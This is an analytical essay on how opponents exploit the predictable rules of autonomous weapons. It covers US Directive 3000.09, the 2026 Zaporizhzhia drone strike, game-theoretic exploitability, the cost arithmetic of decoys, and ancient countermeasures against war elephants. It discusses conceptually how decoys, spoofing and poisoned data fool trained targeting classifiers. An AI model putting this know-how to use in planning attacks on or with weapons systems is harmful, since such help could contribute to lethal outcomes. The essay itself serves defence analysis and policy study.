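# How Adversaries Exploit the Predictable Behaviour of Autonomous Weapons

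## What makes an autonomous weapon predictable

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Ships have carried such guns for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and Russia and Ukraine are now testing small drones that search for targets with a camera and an onboard computer. All such weapons act on rules that their makers set before launch, either by writing them into software or by training a model on examples. An opponent who works out a rule can sometimes use it to make the weapon waste its attack on something worthless or strike the side that launched it.

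The definition follows US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). International forums have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The US one depends on what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is, so a gun running 1980s software can qualify while a far more advanced drone does not if a pilot picks each target. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to also cover software that assigns targets to other weapons.

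Directive 3000.09 has a separate label, semi-autonomous, for weapons that attack only what an operator has selected. It covers many homing weapons, which steer themselves towards a signal such as sound, heat or a radar echo. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave Schneider an example. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile. After some distance, it switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even if that radar is on the roof of a school. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and to an opponent looking for a rule to exploit, the legal label matters much less than that lack of supervision. The history of homing weapons is therefore relevant to autonomous ones.

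### The chain from sensor to strike

An autonomous weapon's work can be split into four stages: sensing, classifying, deciding and acting. Its makers fix something in advance at each stage.

A weapon's sensors determine what can influence it. A coat of paint, for example, has no effect on a seeker built to detect radar emissions. A weapon may also use stored data at this stage. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the Russian V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian intelligence took apart in 2025, compares live camera frames with terrain images loaded before the flight. This lets the drone navigate while jamming blocks satellite positioning.

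Classifying means sorting what the sensor detects into categories. Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank. Its makers decide beforehand which categories exist and which of them the weapon may hit; Horowitz calls the list of permitted targets a target library. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes simpler drones whose machine vision software stores the image of a target and stays locked on as the target moves, but relies on a person to tell one kind of object from another.

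The next stage is the decision to attack. The makers, or the commander planning the mission, set how sure the software must be, which of several candidates it should prefer and when it should give up. Requiring less certainty produces more false positives, where the software classes something as a target when it isn't one, while requiring more lets real targets go by. Directive 3000.09 also requires limits of time and place, and a weapon that cannot finish its attack within them must break off or get further input from an operator. Breaking off is a fallback behaviour, which is what a system does when it loses contact, confidence or a sensor. Fallbacks exist for safety, but an opponent can learn them like any other rule.

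Acting covers steering, the final approach and detonation. A drone that cannot turn tightly enough to avoid a building will hit it, even if its software has correctly identified the target behind it.

Early errors tend to carry through to later stages because the software that makes the decision often receives only a label and a confidence score, not the scene itself. If a classifier labels a haystack as a tank, the weapon can attack the haystack even when every later stage works correctly.

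### Written rules and learned ones

Older autonomous weapons follow rules written by engineers. Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets them automatically. Horowitz calls such systems "essentially deterministic", meaning that the same input produces the same response, and someone with access to the code can predict that response.

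A trained model has no written set of rules to read. Machine learning derives its rules from patterns in enormous amounts of data, as Kramer (2026) explains in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. This lets the software handle unanticipated situations, but it also means that nobody can fully predict what it might do.

Behaviour that even a weapon's makers cannot foresee is hard for an opponent to plan around, but the opponent can still exploit it once they discover it. After training ends and the makers load the model onto a weapon, the model usually stops changing, so it will normally give the same answer to an identical picture. (Horowitz uses the word "deterministic" for trained image classifiers as well.) The result is a behavioural regularity, a reliable response to a certain kind of input, which nobody wrote down and the owner may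 not know about. An opponent who finds it by chance can use it again later.

Such surprises are most likely when the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If a model was trained to recognise tanks from summer photographs of tanks on grass and bare earth, a tank half buried in snow is out of distribution. The model may classify it as a boulder, or classify a snow-covered shed as a tank. A person in doubt would look again, but a basic classifier picks one of its categories, and it can pick the wrong one with a high confidence score.

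How much an adversary gains from a weapon's predictability depends on how fast each side adapts. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, and that it has extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. Machines are therefore not always easier to fool than people. But CSIS adds that the models need continuous updates with real battlefield data because adversaries keep refining their evasion. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data.

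### Spoofing, decoys and panic-like failure

A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a weapon fail or miss. Three kinds of countermeasure exploit the weapon's own rules.

Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that the sensor accepts as real. For instance, a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal can make a drone's software miscalculate its position, so the drone flies to the wrong place. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, is an object or signal designed to be mistaken for a real target. The camera captures the inflatable accurately, but the software misclassifies it as a tank. Spoofing and decoys overlap, because a decoy that gives off heat or a radar echo also produces a false signal.

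Panic-like failure is a sudden shift from the task to a reaction that harms the system's own side, often in many units at once. The term does not imply that machines have feelings. Schneider raised the crudest case, a weapon that turns round and blows up the base it came from. Horowitz was not very worried about this in US forces, arguing that militaries are conservative about weapons and that commanders whose lives depend on a system have every reason to make it reliable. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was less confident. In a letter about the pending revision of Directive 3000.09, Gallego warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", because an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed such efforts, according to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). This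 risk matters because an opponent could gain more from making a weapon misbehave than from destroying it.

Spoofing and decoys exploit a weapon's predictable behaviour, because they succeed when the weapon does exactly what its makers built it to do. A jammer drowns out a signal so that the weapon does not receive it, and a gunner destroys the weapon, so neither needs to know how it would have responded. Directive 3000.09 includes jamming, spoofing and decoys in its definition of "failure", along with coding errors and human mistakes. This grouping suits testers, who have to worry about all of them, but separating jamming from spoofing and decoys is useful for understanding exploitation. Jamming is a borderline case when an opponent uses it to trigger a drone's fallback behaviour and benefits from that behaviour, because the opponent is then exploiting a rule.

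Jamming is also a major reason autonomous drones exist. Horowitz says Russian jamming cut Ukrainian pilots' radio links so often that some Ukrainian weapons now continue to the target by themselves if the link fails in the last kilometre. These weapons are less vulnerable to jamming but depend more on their onboard rules, so opponents have a stronger motive to study those rules.

### How opponents learn a rule

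The easiest way to learn how an autonomous weapon behaves is to watch it. Air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, have seen Russia's tests of autonomous drones concentrate on petrol-station pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, according to DroneXL. The officials do not know why Russia chose those targets. Observation often shows what a weapon attacks but not whether an operator's order, a written rule or a learned rule sent it there.

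Capturing an autonomous weapon can reveal the rule it follows. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that some of the AI-guided drones Russia has tested came down intact. How much investigators can learn from a captured drone depends on how well its makers protected it. They can identify a supplier from a circuit board and, if the software is readable, may also find the rule. Ukrainian investigators have found the same small Nvidia computer in four families of Russian weapon, including a cruise missile, DroneXL reports. This does not show that all four run the same model, but if they did, a flaw found in one would be present in all, and many weapons could fail together for the same reason (a common-mode failure).

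An opponent can learn a good deal more from published material. Ukraine's military intelligence posts the components of captured Russian weapons in a public database. Nvidia sells the computer in question to students and startups. Directive 3000.09 states that an American weapon must break off or seek further input when it cannot complete an attack within its limits, although it gives no details of any particular weapon. The use of civilian technology adds to this published material. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum says that the national security agencies are to adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for their missions. An opponent can download the same open-source models, though not the private data on which a contractor may later retrain them.

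Anything learned in these ways can become outdated, because the owner can change the software. The owner is also studying the same flights. Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the Times that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The best-documented recent case of a captured rule comes from Minaiev's city. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station there that its operators had programmed as its destination. According to the Ukrainian account, once the drone was close to the station, its onboard software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old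 student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage established this, and Kramer reported their findings on 24 August. The drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them by radio. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. DroneXL notes that the lack of a radio link proves little by itself, since decades-old autopilot technology can fly a drone to stored coordinates. Inside the drones, investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which a simple autopilot would not need. The minicomputers are not proof either, because the V2U uses the same computer to navigate over terrain.

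The computer module had no encryption, and Ukrainian officials say they could view the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Until Russia changes that list, anyone who has it knows what the drone will look for.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters photographed modules inside two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reading of the code depends on Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Their account is consistent with an earlier report. *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described autonomous Molniyas in the region on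 3 July, before the strike.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her claim covers only civilian deaths and Russian drones. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test about two years before Kramer's article. In the Russian attack, people chose the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there. The drone probably still counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because a general class of objects such as propane tanks is not a target that an operator has selected. A lawyer could reply that the tanks at one named station are a specific group.

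According to the published accounts, this drone failed to steer around a building, and no Ukrainian countermeasure was involved. The people it killed died because the last stage of the chain failed.

### Why owners want predictable weapons

Horowitz stresses that the law of war makes people responsible for an autonomous weapon's attacks. Commanders and operators must ensure that an attack distinguishes civilians from combatants and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive relative to the military gain. They cannot judge either without a fair idea of what the weapon will do. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires legal reviews, realistic tests and training that teaches operators a system's limits, and the White House wants fielded AI to be "robust, steerable, controllable".

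All of this pushes makers towards stable rules that people can test and explain, but opponents look for stable rules to exploit. An owner could have the weapon vary its behaviour at random, but lawyers would have to approve every variation. Keeping the rules secret helps until the enemy recovers an intact drone. A weapon so cautious that nothing can provoke it into a wrong attack may be useless, and the directive states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

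A commander most needs to predict the result of using the weapon, which depends on both the weapon's rules and what its sensors detect. An opponent who controls what the sensors detect can change the result without changing the rules. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", but a weapon can follow all its rules and still fail to do so.

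## Why a fixed rule can be exploited: the theory

An opponent who knows the rule a weapon follows may gain a great deal or nothing, depending on the rule. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, measures this gain as exploitability. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formula for a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Exploitability is what the opponent gets from the best reply to the fixed strategy, minus what the opponent would get if both sides played as well as possible.

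### A weapon with two modes

Suppose a weapon can home on heat (mode A) or on radar echoes (mode B). The opponent can prepare a heat decoy (counter a) or a radar decoy (counter b), but not both. The numbers are the weapon's chances of hitting a real target.

| Weapon's strategy | Against a | Against b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A 40% of the time, B 60%, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

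If the weapon uses A with probability p, it hits with probability 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p) against a, and 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) against b. Both equal 0.5 when p = 0.4. Any other value of p lowers the hit probability against one of the counters, and an opponent who knows p will pick that one. So 0.5 is the most the owner can guarantee. "Always A" guarantees only 0.2 and "always B" only 0.3, so their exploitability, the shortfall from 0.5, is 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

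The 40% mix is the owner's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The opponent's strategy is to use each counter half the time. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains that in a zero-sum game, equilibrium play gives the best result available against an opponent who always responds perfectly.

Real opponents often don't respond perfectly, and a fixed rule may do no harm until they learn it. Against someone who tosses a coin between a and b, "always A" averages 0.5, the same as the mix. Against someone who owns only radar decoys, it hits 80% of the time, much better than the mix. A weapon with a good record in its first months may just be facing opponents who have not yet learned its rule.

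Switching modes on a regular schedule doesn't prevent exploitation. If the weapon alternates A, B, A, B, an opponent who notices can alternate a, b, a, b and hold its average hit rate to 0.25. But a rule can be public without being exploitable. If mode B hit 0.85 of the time against b instead of 0.3, it would beat A whatever the opponent did, and the owner could announce "always B" without giving the opponent an advantage.

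An opponent can search for the best counter without solving any equations. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that once one side's strategy is fixed, the other side faces an ordinary learning problem, which standard trial-and-error training can tackle. Researchers have beaten very strong Go-playing programs this way. The method needs many practice runs against the weapon or a good copy of it, which is one reason captured weapons are useful to an opponent. It also gives only a minimum estimate of how exploitable the weapon is, because the training may have missed a better counter.

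The game leaves out some of the worst outcomes. A hit chance cannot fall below zero, so the table cannot represent a weapon that attacks its own side. A zero-sum game also cannot represent a strike that is a loss for both sides, as a strike on a school can be. Finally, the game assumes that both sides know the hit chances, but in a real war each would have to estimate them.

### The arithmetic of decoys

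Decoys work through a weapon's false positives. Suppose there are N real targets and D decoys. The software accepts a real target with probability t, the detection rate, and a decoy with probability f, the false-positive rate. If the owner fires one shot at everything the software accepts and every shot lands, the share that land on real targets is

tN / (tN + fD)

With 10 targets, 30 decoys, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, nine shots go to real targets and nine to decoys, so the share of shots going to real targets is 50%. If retraining cuts f to 0.1, only three shots go to decoys and the share rises to 75%. Raising t to 1.0 while f stays at 0.3 helps much less, lifting the share to just 53%.

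The opponent can cancel the benefit of the retraining by putting out more decoys. At f = 0.1, 90 decoys bring the share of shots that land on real targets back to one half. The owner could also require more certainty before the weapon fires, but that usually lowers t along with f. If t falls to 0.6 and f to 0.1, then with 30 decoys two thirds of the shots land on real targets, but four of the ten targets escape attack.

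Adding a second sensor can restore the share to three quarters, but not if the same decoys fool both sensors. Suppose both sensors have the original rates, err independently, and must agree before the weapon attacks. Then t becomes 0.81 and f becomes 0.09, and the share is again three quarters. But an opponent can build decoys that both give off heat and return a radar echo. If every decoy that fools one sensor fools the other, f stays at 0.3 and the share drops to 47%, slightly worse than with one sensor, because the second sensor still rejects some real targets.

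Errors also tend to come in groups. A trained model that mistakes one inflatable tank for a real one will probably make the same mistake with every copy. An average of nine wasted shots may therefore come from some battles in which no decoy works and others in which all 30 do. When all 30 work, less than a quarter of the owner's shots go to real targets.

### Cost per shot

If a shot costs c, each decoy wastes fc of the owner's money on average, so a decoy is worth building when fc is more than its price. Suppose each decoy in the example costs $1,000 and each shot $10,000. At f = 0.3, the opponent spends $30,000 on decoys and the owner wastes $90,000 shooting at them. At f = 0.1, the owner wastes only $30,000, so the opponent breaks even.

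Real prices can be far more lopsided. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts the unarmed decoy drones that Russia sends over Ukraine at under $10,000 each, and a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded partly by building cheaper interceptors, including one that costs $2,500. At that price, Ukraine may spend less shooting at every decoy than Russia spends making them. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that develops decoys, also asks whether a deception gives the side using it freedom of action. A decoy that costs more than the interceptor fired at it can still be worth using if it lets a convoy through.

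Low cost also helps the owner of autonomous weapons, who can afford to lose many cheap drones out of thousands. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND Corporation analysis that uses Lanchester's square law, an old model of attrition in which a side's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. In its example, 950 cheap drones beat 300 jets that are each nine times as lethal, since 950² is 902,500 and 9 × 300² is 810,000. But a countermeasure that cut every drone's effectiveness by a little over a tenth would reverse the result, and drones that all run the same model are exposed to that kind of common-mode failure.

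### How long a countermeasure lasts

In the priced example, each batch of decoys gains the opponent $60,000 until the owner retrains the software, and nothing after that. If the decoy cost $300,000 to design, the opponent needs five batches to recover the money. If the owner retrains after the third batch, the opponent loses $120,000 overall, even though all three batches worked.

Using a countermeasure can also give it away. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this problem for attacks on computer systems. They adapted an earlier model from Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, which dealt with double agents, cracked codes and new weapons, so the reasoning carries over fairly naturally to tricks against autonomous weapons. A trick has two properties in the model. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner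 uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if its owner holds it back. The owner of the trick waits until the stakes, s, reach some threshold, T. Its value is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain from each use and w discounts future gains. Axelrod and Iliev worked an example in which the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If using the trick adds no risk of losing it (S = 0.8), the best policy is to use it every year, and it is worth 12.5. If using it nearly always gives it away (S = 0.1), the best policy is to wait for stakes of 3 or more, and it is worth 4.29. The trick is equally effective in both cases.

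For an autonomous weapon, stealth would be high if the owner could not tell why drones were missing. Persistence would be low if the owner retrained often, because an update might remove the flaw before anyone had used it. The model implies that if updates are frequent, opponents should use their tricks early, even in minor fights, where the owner can learn about them without losing much. If the weapon rarely changes but its owner investigates every failure, the model implies that opponents should save their best trick for a decisive battle, so a long record without failures is weak evidence that no trick exists.

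The model treats P and S as fixed, but an owner will probably investigate a lost battle more thoroughly than a lost drone. A trick can also still work after it has been exposed, at least against people. In *Stratagem*, a study of deception and surprise in war from 1914 to 1968, Whaley (1969) found ten cases in which one side obtained detailed documents about the other's plans. The victims believed all five sets that were fake, although planting false papers was already an ancient ruse, and dismissed four of the five that were genuine. Exposure may do more to stop a trick from working against software, since, as Maurin notes, a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake.

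### Does AI favour the deceiver?

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that AI could help those who hide at least as much as those who look for them. They reasoned that a hiding force knows where its units are and can study how they appear to sensors, while the finder has to build its software from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They also thought that generative adversarial networks could produce convincing fake sensor signatures of military targets. In these networks, one program produces imitations, another tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that worsen the enemy's picture of the battlefield.

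They also doubted that more sensors would solve the problem, because someone has to combine the readings. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND analysis by Burdette and six colleagues (2026), develops this point. According to ScienceBlog, it describes combining readings as NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to solve every case quickly as the number of readings grows. This limits a headquarters tracking thousands of objects, but it matters less to a drone looking at one vehicle, which needs only a good approximate answer.

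The historical evidence for deception comes mainly from a study by Whaley. Its main table includes 56 large operations that used deception, and the victim was surprised in 49 of them. The Allied deception before the 1944 Normandy landings occupied perhaps 2,000 people, many of them part-time, and helped to keep 19 German divisions at the Pas-de-Calais waiting for an invasion that never came. But the comparison cases were operations already known to involve neither surprise nor deception, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often surprise succeeds without deception. Whaley also conceded that the counts could not prove causation, since generals who like deception might simply be better generals. All the victims were human staffs, whose expectations a deceiver could exploit.

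Still, one of Whaley's conclusions fits software well. The best deception leaves the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong" rather than unsure. A classifier that gives a decoy a high confidence score is wrong in much the same way.

The opposing view is that AI defeats concealment. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects AI's ability to process large amounts of information to make military forces much harder to hide. The Australian defence paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* judges machine learning better and much faster than people at finding things in clutter. CSIS's reports from Ukraine of software that recognises targets despite decoys also support this view. If the owner can also retrain the software in days, each new decoy will work only briefly.

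These positions are closer than they look, since Scharre concludes that transparency will put a premium on decoys, and the Australian paper adds that AI's skill at finding things lacks robustness. They differ mostly over how quickly each side learns from its mistakes. The deceiver has an advantage here that faster computers don't remove. Someone who puts out a decoy can see whether it drew fire, but the weapon's owner may never find out that the "tank" was rubber, and retraining a model on that strike as a success would make it worse. Opponents can also corrupt the data on purpose. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese forces are learning to feed junk or poisoned data into an enemy's systems and to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

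Faster retraining therefore helps the weapon's owner only if the owner can check what it hit. This is often possible close to the target, with good video and a quick inspection afterwards. It usually isn't possible deep behind enemy lines, so the argument that the deceiver has the advantage is stronger there. There is little direct evidence. Maurin saw Russian soldiers react to a faked radio call, but describes the effect of such deception on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

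### Would random behaviour help?

In the two-mode game, the better of the two fixed choices, "always B", guarantees a hit chance of 0.3, and choosing at random in the right proportions raises that to 0.5. An opponent who captures a weapon and reads "40% A" in its software still doesn't know which mode the next weapon will use, provided the random draw is unpredictable. The percentages need not be exact, since any share of A between 30% and 50% guarantees a hit chance of at least 0.45.

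Whaley was much less keen on randomness. He thought a commander who suspects deception should act at random only when little is at stake or a long shot is worth the gamble. The disagreement comes from how many times the decision is made. A general defending a coast guesses once and may lose the war if he is wrong, whereas the owner of a thousand drones cares about the average result over many guesses.

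Routes, arrival times and the mix of sensors are good things to vary. Random routes make ambushes harder, random timing stops defenders from resting between attacks, and a changing sensor mix forces the opponent to build several kinds of decoy. This variation doesn't change what the weapon may attack, but it complicates testing, since five routes, four arrival times and three sensor mixes make 60 combinations. Commanders also have to keep the drones clear of their own troops and aircraft, so the variation has to stay within boundaries that those troops know. Switching between modes doesn't protect against a weakness they all share.

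If a weapon set its list of permitted targets, its limits of time and place, or its conditions for breaking off at random, commanders could hardly judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful. The opponent has more freedom, because military deception is a long-established and legitimate method of war, subject to specific and generally narrow prohibitions, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026). The weapon's owner therefore cannot count on the law to keep decoys off the battlefield.

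Random hesitation would not defeat those decoys even if lawyers approved it. Suppose the weapon ignored a random half of the objects its software accepted. In the decoy example, t would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and f from 0.3 to 0.15. Half the shots would still hit decoys, and the weapon would hit half as many real targets.

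## The historical record of countermeasures against animals in war

Armies used elephants in battle for more than two thousand years, and the animals caused some of the same problems as autonomous weapons. Trainers prepared the elephant and a commander decided where to send it, but during the fight it also acted on what it saw, heard and felt. A driver, or mahout, sat on its neck and could steer it as long as he stayed alive and the elephant obeyed. Opponents noticed that most elephants would not keep walking on something that hurt their feet, turned away from heavy missile fire, and preferred an open path to a line of spears.

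Commanders usually put elephants in front of their own infantry or cavalry, so an elephant that turned back ran into their own troops. The evidence comes mainly from Greek and Roman writers, some of whom lived centuries after the battles they describe.

### Spikes at Gaza and a ditch at Panormus

In 312 BC Ptolemy, the ruler of Egypt, and his ally Seleucus fought the general Demetrius near Gaza. According to HistoryNet, Demetrius had 43 Indian elephants and placed 30 of them in front of the strong cavalry force on his left. Ptolemy and Seleucus learned of this formation before the battle. They laid spiked planks linked by chains in the elephants' path and posted javelin throwers to cover the planks. The spikes stopped the elephants, the missile troops shot the drivers, and Ptolemy's side captured the animals. Demetrius's cavalry then fled.

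The ancient source is book 19 of the history by Diodorus of Sicily, who wrote more than 250 years later. Historians usually trace this part of his work to Hieronymus of Cardia, an officer who served Demetrius's family. The account is probably sound in outline, because a supporter of Demetrius had little reason to invent the loss of his elephants, though he might have preferred to blame the defeat on a trap rather than on Demetrius's judgement.

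At Panormus (now Palermo) in 250 BC, the Roman commander Lucius Caecilius Metellus got a similar result with a ditch and javelins. The Romans had been avoiding level ground because Carthaginian elephants had trampled much of a Roman army in North Africa in 255 BC. Metellus let the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal ravage the crops up to the city walls, then sent out light troops to harass the Carthaginians, with orders to drop back into a ditch if the elephants charged. According to the Greek historian Polybius, the drivers rushed ahead to impress Hasdrubal. At the ditch, the elephants came under fire from the wall and from fresh troops in front of it. They turned and trampled their own side, and Metellus attacked the disordered flank. He captured ten elephants with their drivers and rounded up the others after the battle.

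Although Polybius wrote roughly a century later, he had read histories favourable to each side, which makes this one of the better-attested cases. It also shows how much a countermeasure can depend on people's behaviour. The ditch would have achieved little if the drivers had waited for orders, and part of the elephants' fearsome reputation came from the Romans' refusal to fight them.

### Fire at Megara and slingers at Thapsus

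The most famous countermeasure, the use of burning pigs against elephants, has much weaker evidence behind it. In about 266 BC Antigonus Gonatas, king of Macedon, besieged the Greek city of Megara with elephants. Polyaenus writes in *Stratagems* that the Megarians smeared pigs with pitch, set them alight and let them loose among the elephants, which scattered. Aelian gives nearly the same account in *On the Nature of Animals* and suggests that elephants may hate pigs by instinct or dread their squealing.

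Polyaenus and Aelian both wrote more than four hundred years after the siege. *Polyaenus Strat. 8.23.5 and Caesar's British Elephant* notes that other sources corroborate most of the military incidents in Polyaenus's collection. In *Were pigs set on fire to fight elephants?*, Gerrard argues that Aelian's version adds little corroboration because the two writers probably shared a lost source, and he rates the claim "half true". Polyaenus collected clever tricks and Aelian collected marvels, and neither explains how the Megarians kept the burning pigs from running back into the city. As supporting evidence, Gerrard cites an Italian bronze bar with an elephant on one face and a pig on the other, which may commemorate an earlier Roman use of pigs, against King Pyrrhus in 275 BC. Time mentions a rival theory that the defenders catapulted burning carcasses over the walls, which would mean that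 squealing played no part in driving off the elephants.

Even if the pigs worked, they did not save Megara. Antigonus took the city.

The battle of Thapsus, in what is now Tunisia, offers firmer evidence that noise and missiles together could turn elephants back. In 46 BC Julius Caesar fought a rival Roman army there, led by Metellus Scipio, whose elephants came from King Juba of Numidia. *Caesar's African War*, by an unknown author who wrote soon afterwards, describes slingers and archers on Caesar's right wing shooting rapid volleys at the elephants. The stones, the lead bullets and the whizzing of the slings terrified the animals, which turned round, trampled the packed troops behind them and ran for the half-built gates of Scipio's camp. The cavalry posted beside them also fled, and Caesar captured 64 elephants.

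Cassius Dio, writing more than 250 years later in *Roman History*, also says that slings and arrows threw the elephants into confusion. Appian, however, says in *Civil Wars* that Scipio had only thirty elephants and that Caesar's fifth legion beat them through sheer courage in a long and doubtful battle. All three accounts agree that the elephants failed, but leave some doubt about how much the slingers contributed.

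### Open lanes at Zama

At Zama in 202 BC, Hannibal placed more than eighty elephants in front of the Carthaginian army, and Scipio Africanus prepared for them to keep advancing. Roman infantry normally formed up like a chequerboard, with the units of the second line covering the gaps in the first. Scipio instead put the units directly behind one another, which left straight lanes through the army. He filled the front of the lanes with light troops, who had orders to retreat down them or step aside if the elephants drove them back.

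Polybius reports that trumpets and bugles startled some of the elephants at the outset, and they ran back into the Numidian cavalry on Hannibal's left. Scipio's ally Massinissa charged at once. Other elephants fought the light troops, with heavy losses on both sides, and then escaped down the lanes without harming the main Roman line. The rest fled to one side, where cavalry met them with javelins.

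Spikes and missiles worked by hurting the animal. The lanes let it avoid a solid block of armed men, as it already preferred to do, so it could charge at full strength and still hit very little. Using lanes was the ancient method closest to exploiting a weapon's normal behaviour.

Polybius was born at about the time of the battle of Zama and knew Gaius Laelius, who commanded cavalry in it. That gave him good access to Roman memories of the battle, but also a reason to praise Scipio's foresight. He doesn't say how many elephants went down the lanes, so nobody can separate the effect of the lanes from that of the trumpets and javelins.

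### How the owners adapted

Owners first tried to accustom their animals to whatever had frightened them. Polyaenus writes that Antigonus had his Indian trainers raise pigs among the elephants so that the elephants would get used to the sight and noise of them. Aelian reports the same practice but adds "so it is said". He also describes Persians preparing horses for war with clanging bronze and straw-stuffed dummies to trample. Gerrard mentions that Perseus, a later king of Macedon, built wooden elephants with a trumpeter inside to prepare his horses for real ones. No surviving account describes a second attack with pigs on Antigonus's elephants, so it is unknown whether the training helped.

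Before the battle of Thapsus, Metellus Scipio ran something close to a red-team exercise with his elephants. A line of slingers played the enemy and threw small stones at them, and when the animals turned, troops behind them threw stones to drive them forward again. The *African War* accepts that this worked, slowly, but comments that even well-trained elephants are "equally dangerous to both sides" in battle. At Thapsus, the elephants ran from slingers, the kind of attack they had been trained to face.

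The drill used small stones, whereas Caesar's men shot lead bullets in massed volleys, so it may have been too gentle to prepare the elephants. Juba had also lent Scipio only thirty elephants at the time of the drill, fewer than half the number Caesar captured, so many of the animals at Thapsus may never have taken part in it.

Politics may also have shaped the story. Schenk (2020), in *Scipio und die Elephanten*, notes that Cassius Dio does not mention the drill, and argues that the *African War* uses it to make Scipio look foreign and reckless beside Caesar, who is building a proper Roman camp. Schenk also finds it unlikely that elephants from Juba's army would have arrived untrained. The drill may well have happened, but the claim that such training is nearly useless comes from a partisan writer.

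Caesar prepared to face the enemy's elephants by having others brought over from Italy, so that his soldiers could learn which parts the armour left exposed. The cavalry practised throwing dummy javelins at them, and the horses got used to their smell and trumpeting.

Some armies had a way to stop elephants they could no longer control. A single runaway could ruin a charge. Plutarch relates that in a battle of 209 BC a Roman officer struck Hannibal's leading elephant with the spike of a standard, and it turned back into the one behind and threw the rest into confusion. Two years later Hannibal's brother, another Hasdrubal, brought ten elephants to the river Metaurus in Italy. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, their drivers carried a mallet and chisel and could kill a runaway with one blow at the base of the skull. The Roman historian Livy credits Hasdrubal with introducing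 the method and writes that the drivers killed more of the elephants that day than the enemy did.

This was an early emergency stop, a feature that testers of modern weapons also have to examine. It sacrificed the elephant to save the troops around it, and it required a living driver within reach of the animal's neck. At Gaza, the enemy had also targeted the drivers. It is also uncertain how much Hasdrubal's men used the chisel. Livy wrote nearly two hundred years after the battle. Polybius, who wrote much earlier, says that six elephants died with their drivers and that the other four broke through the lines and were later caught without drivers. His account makes it unlikely that any driver calmly killed his elephant and survived.

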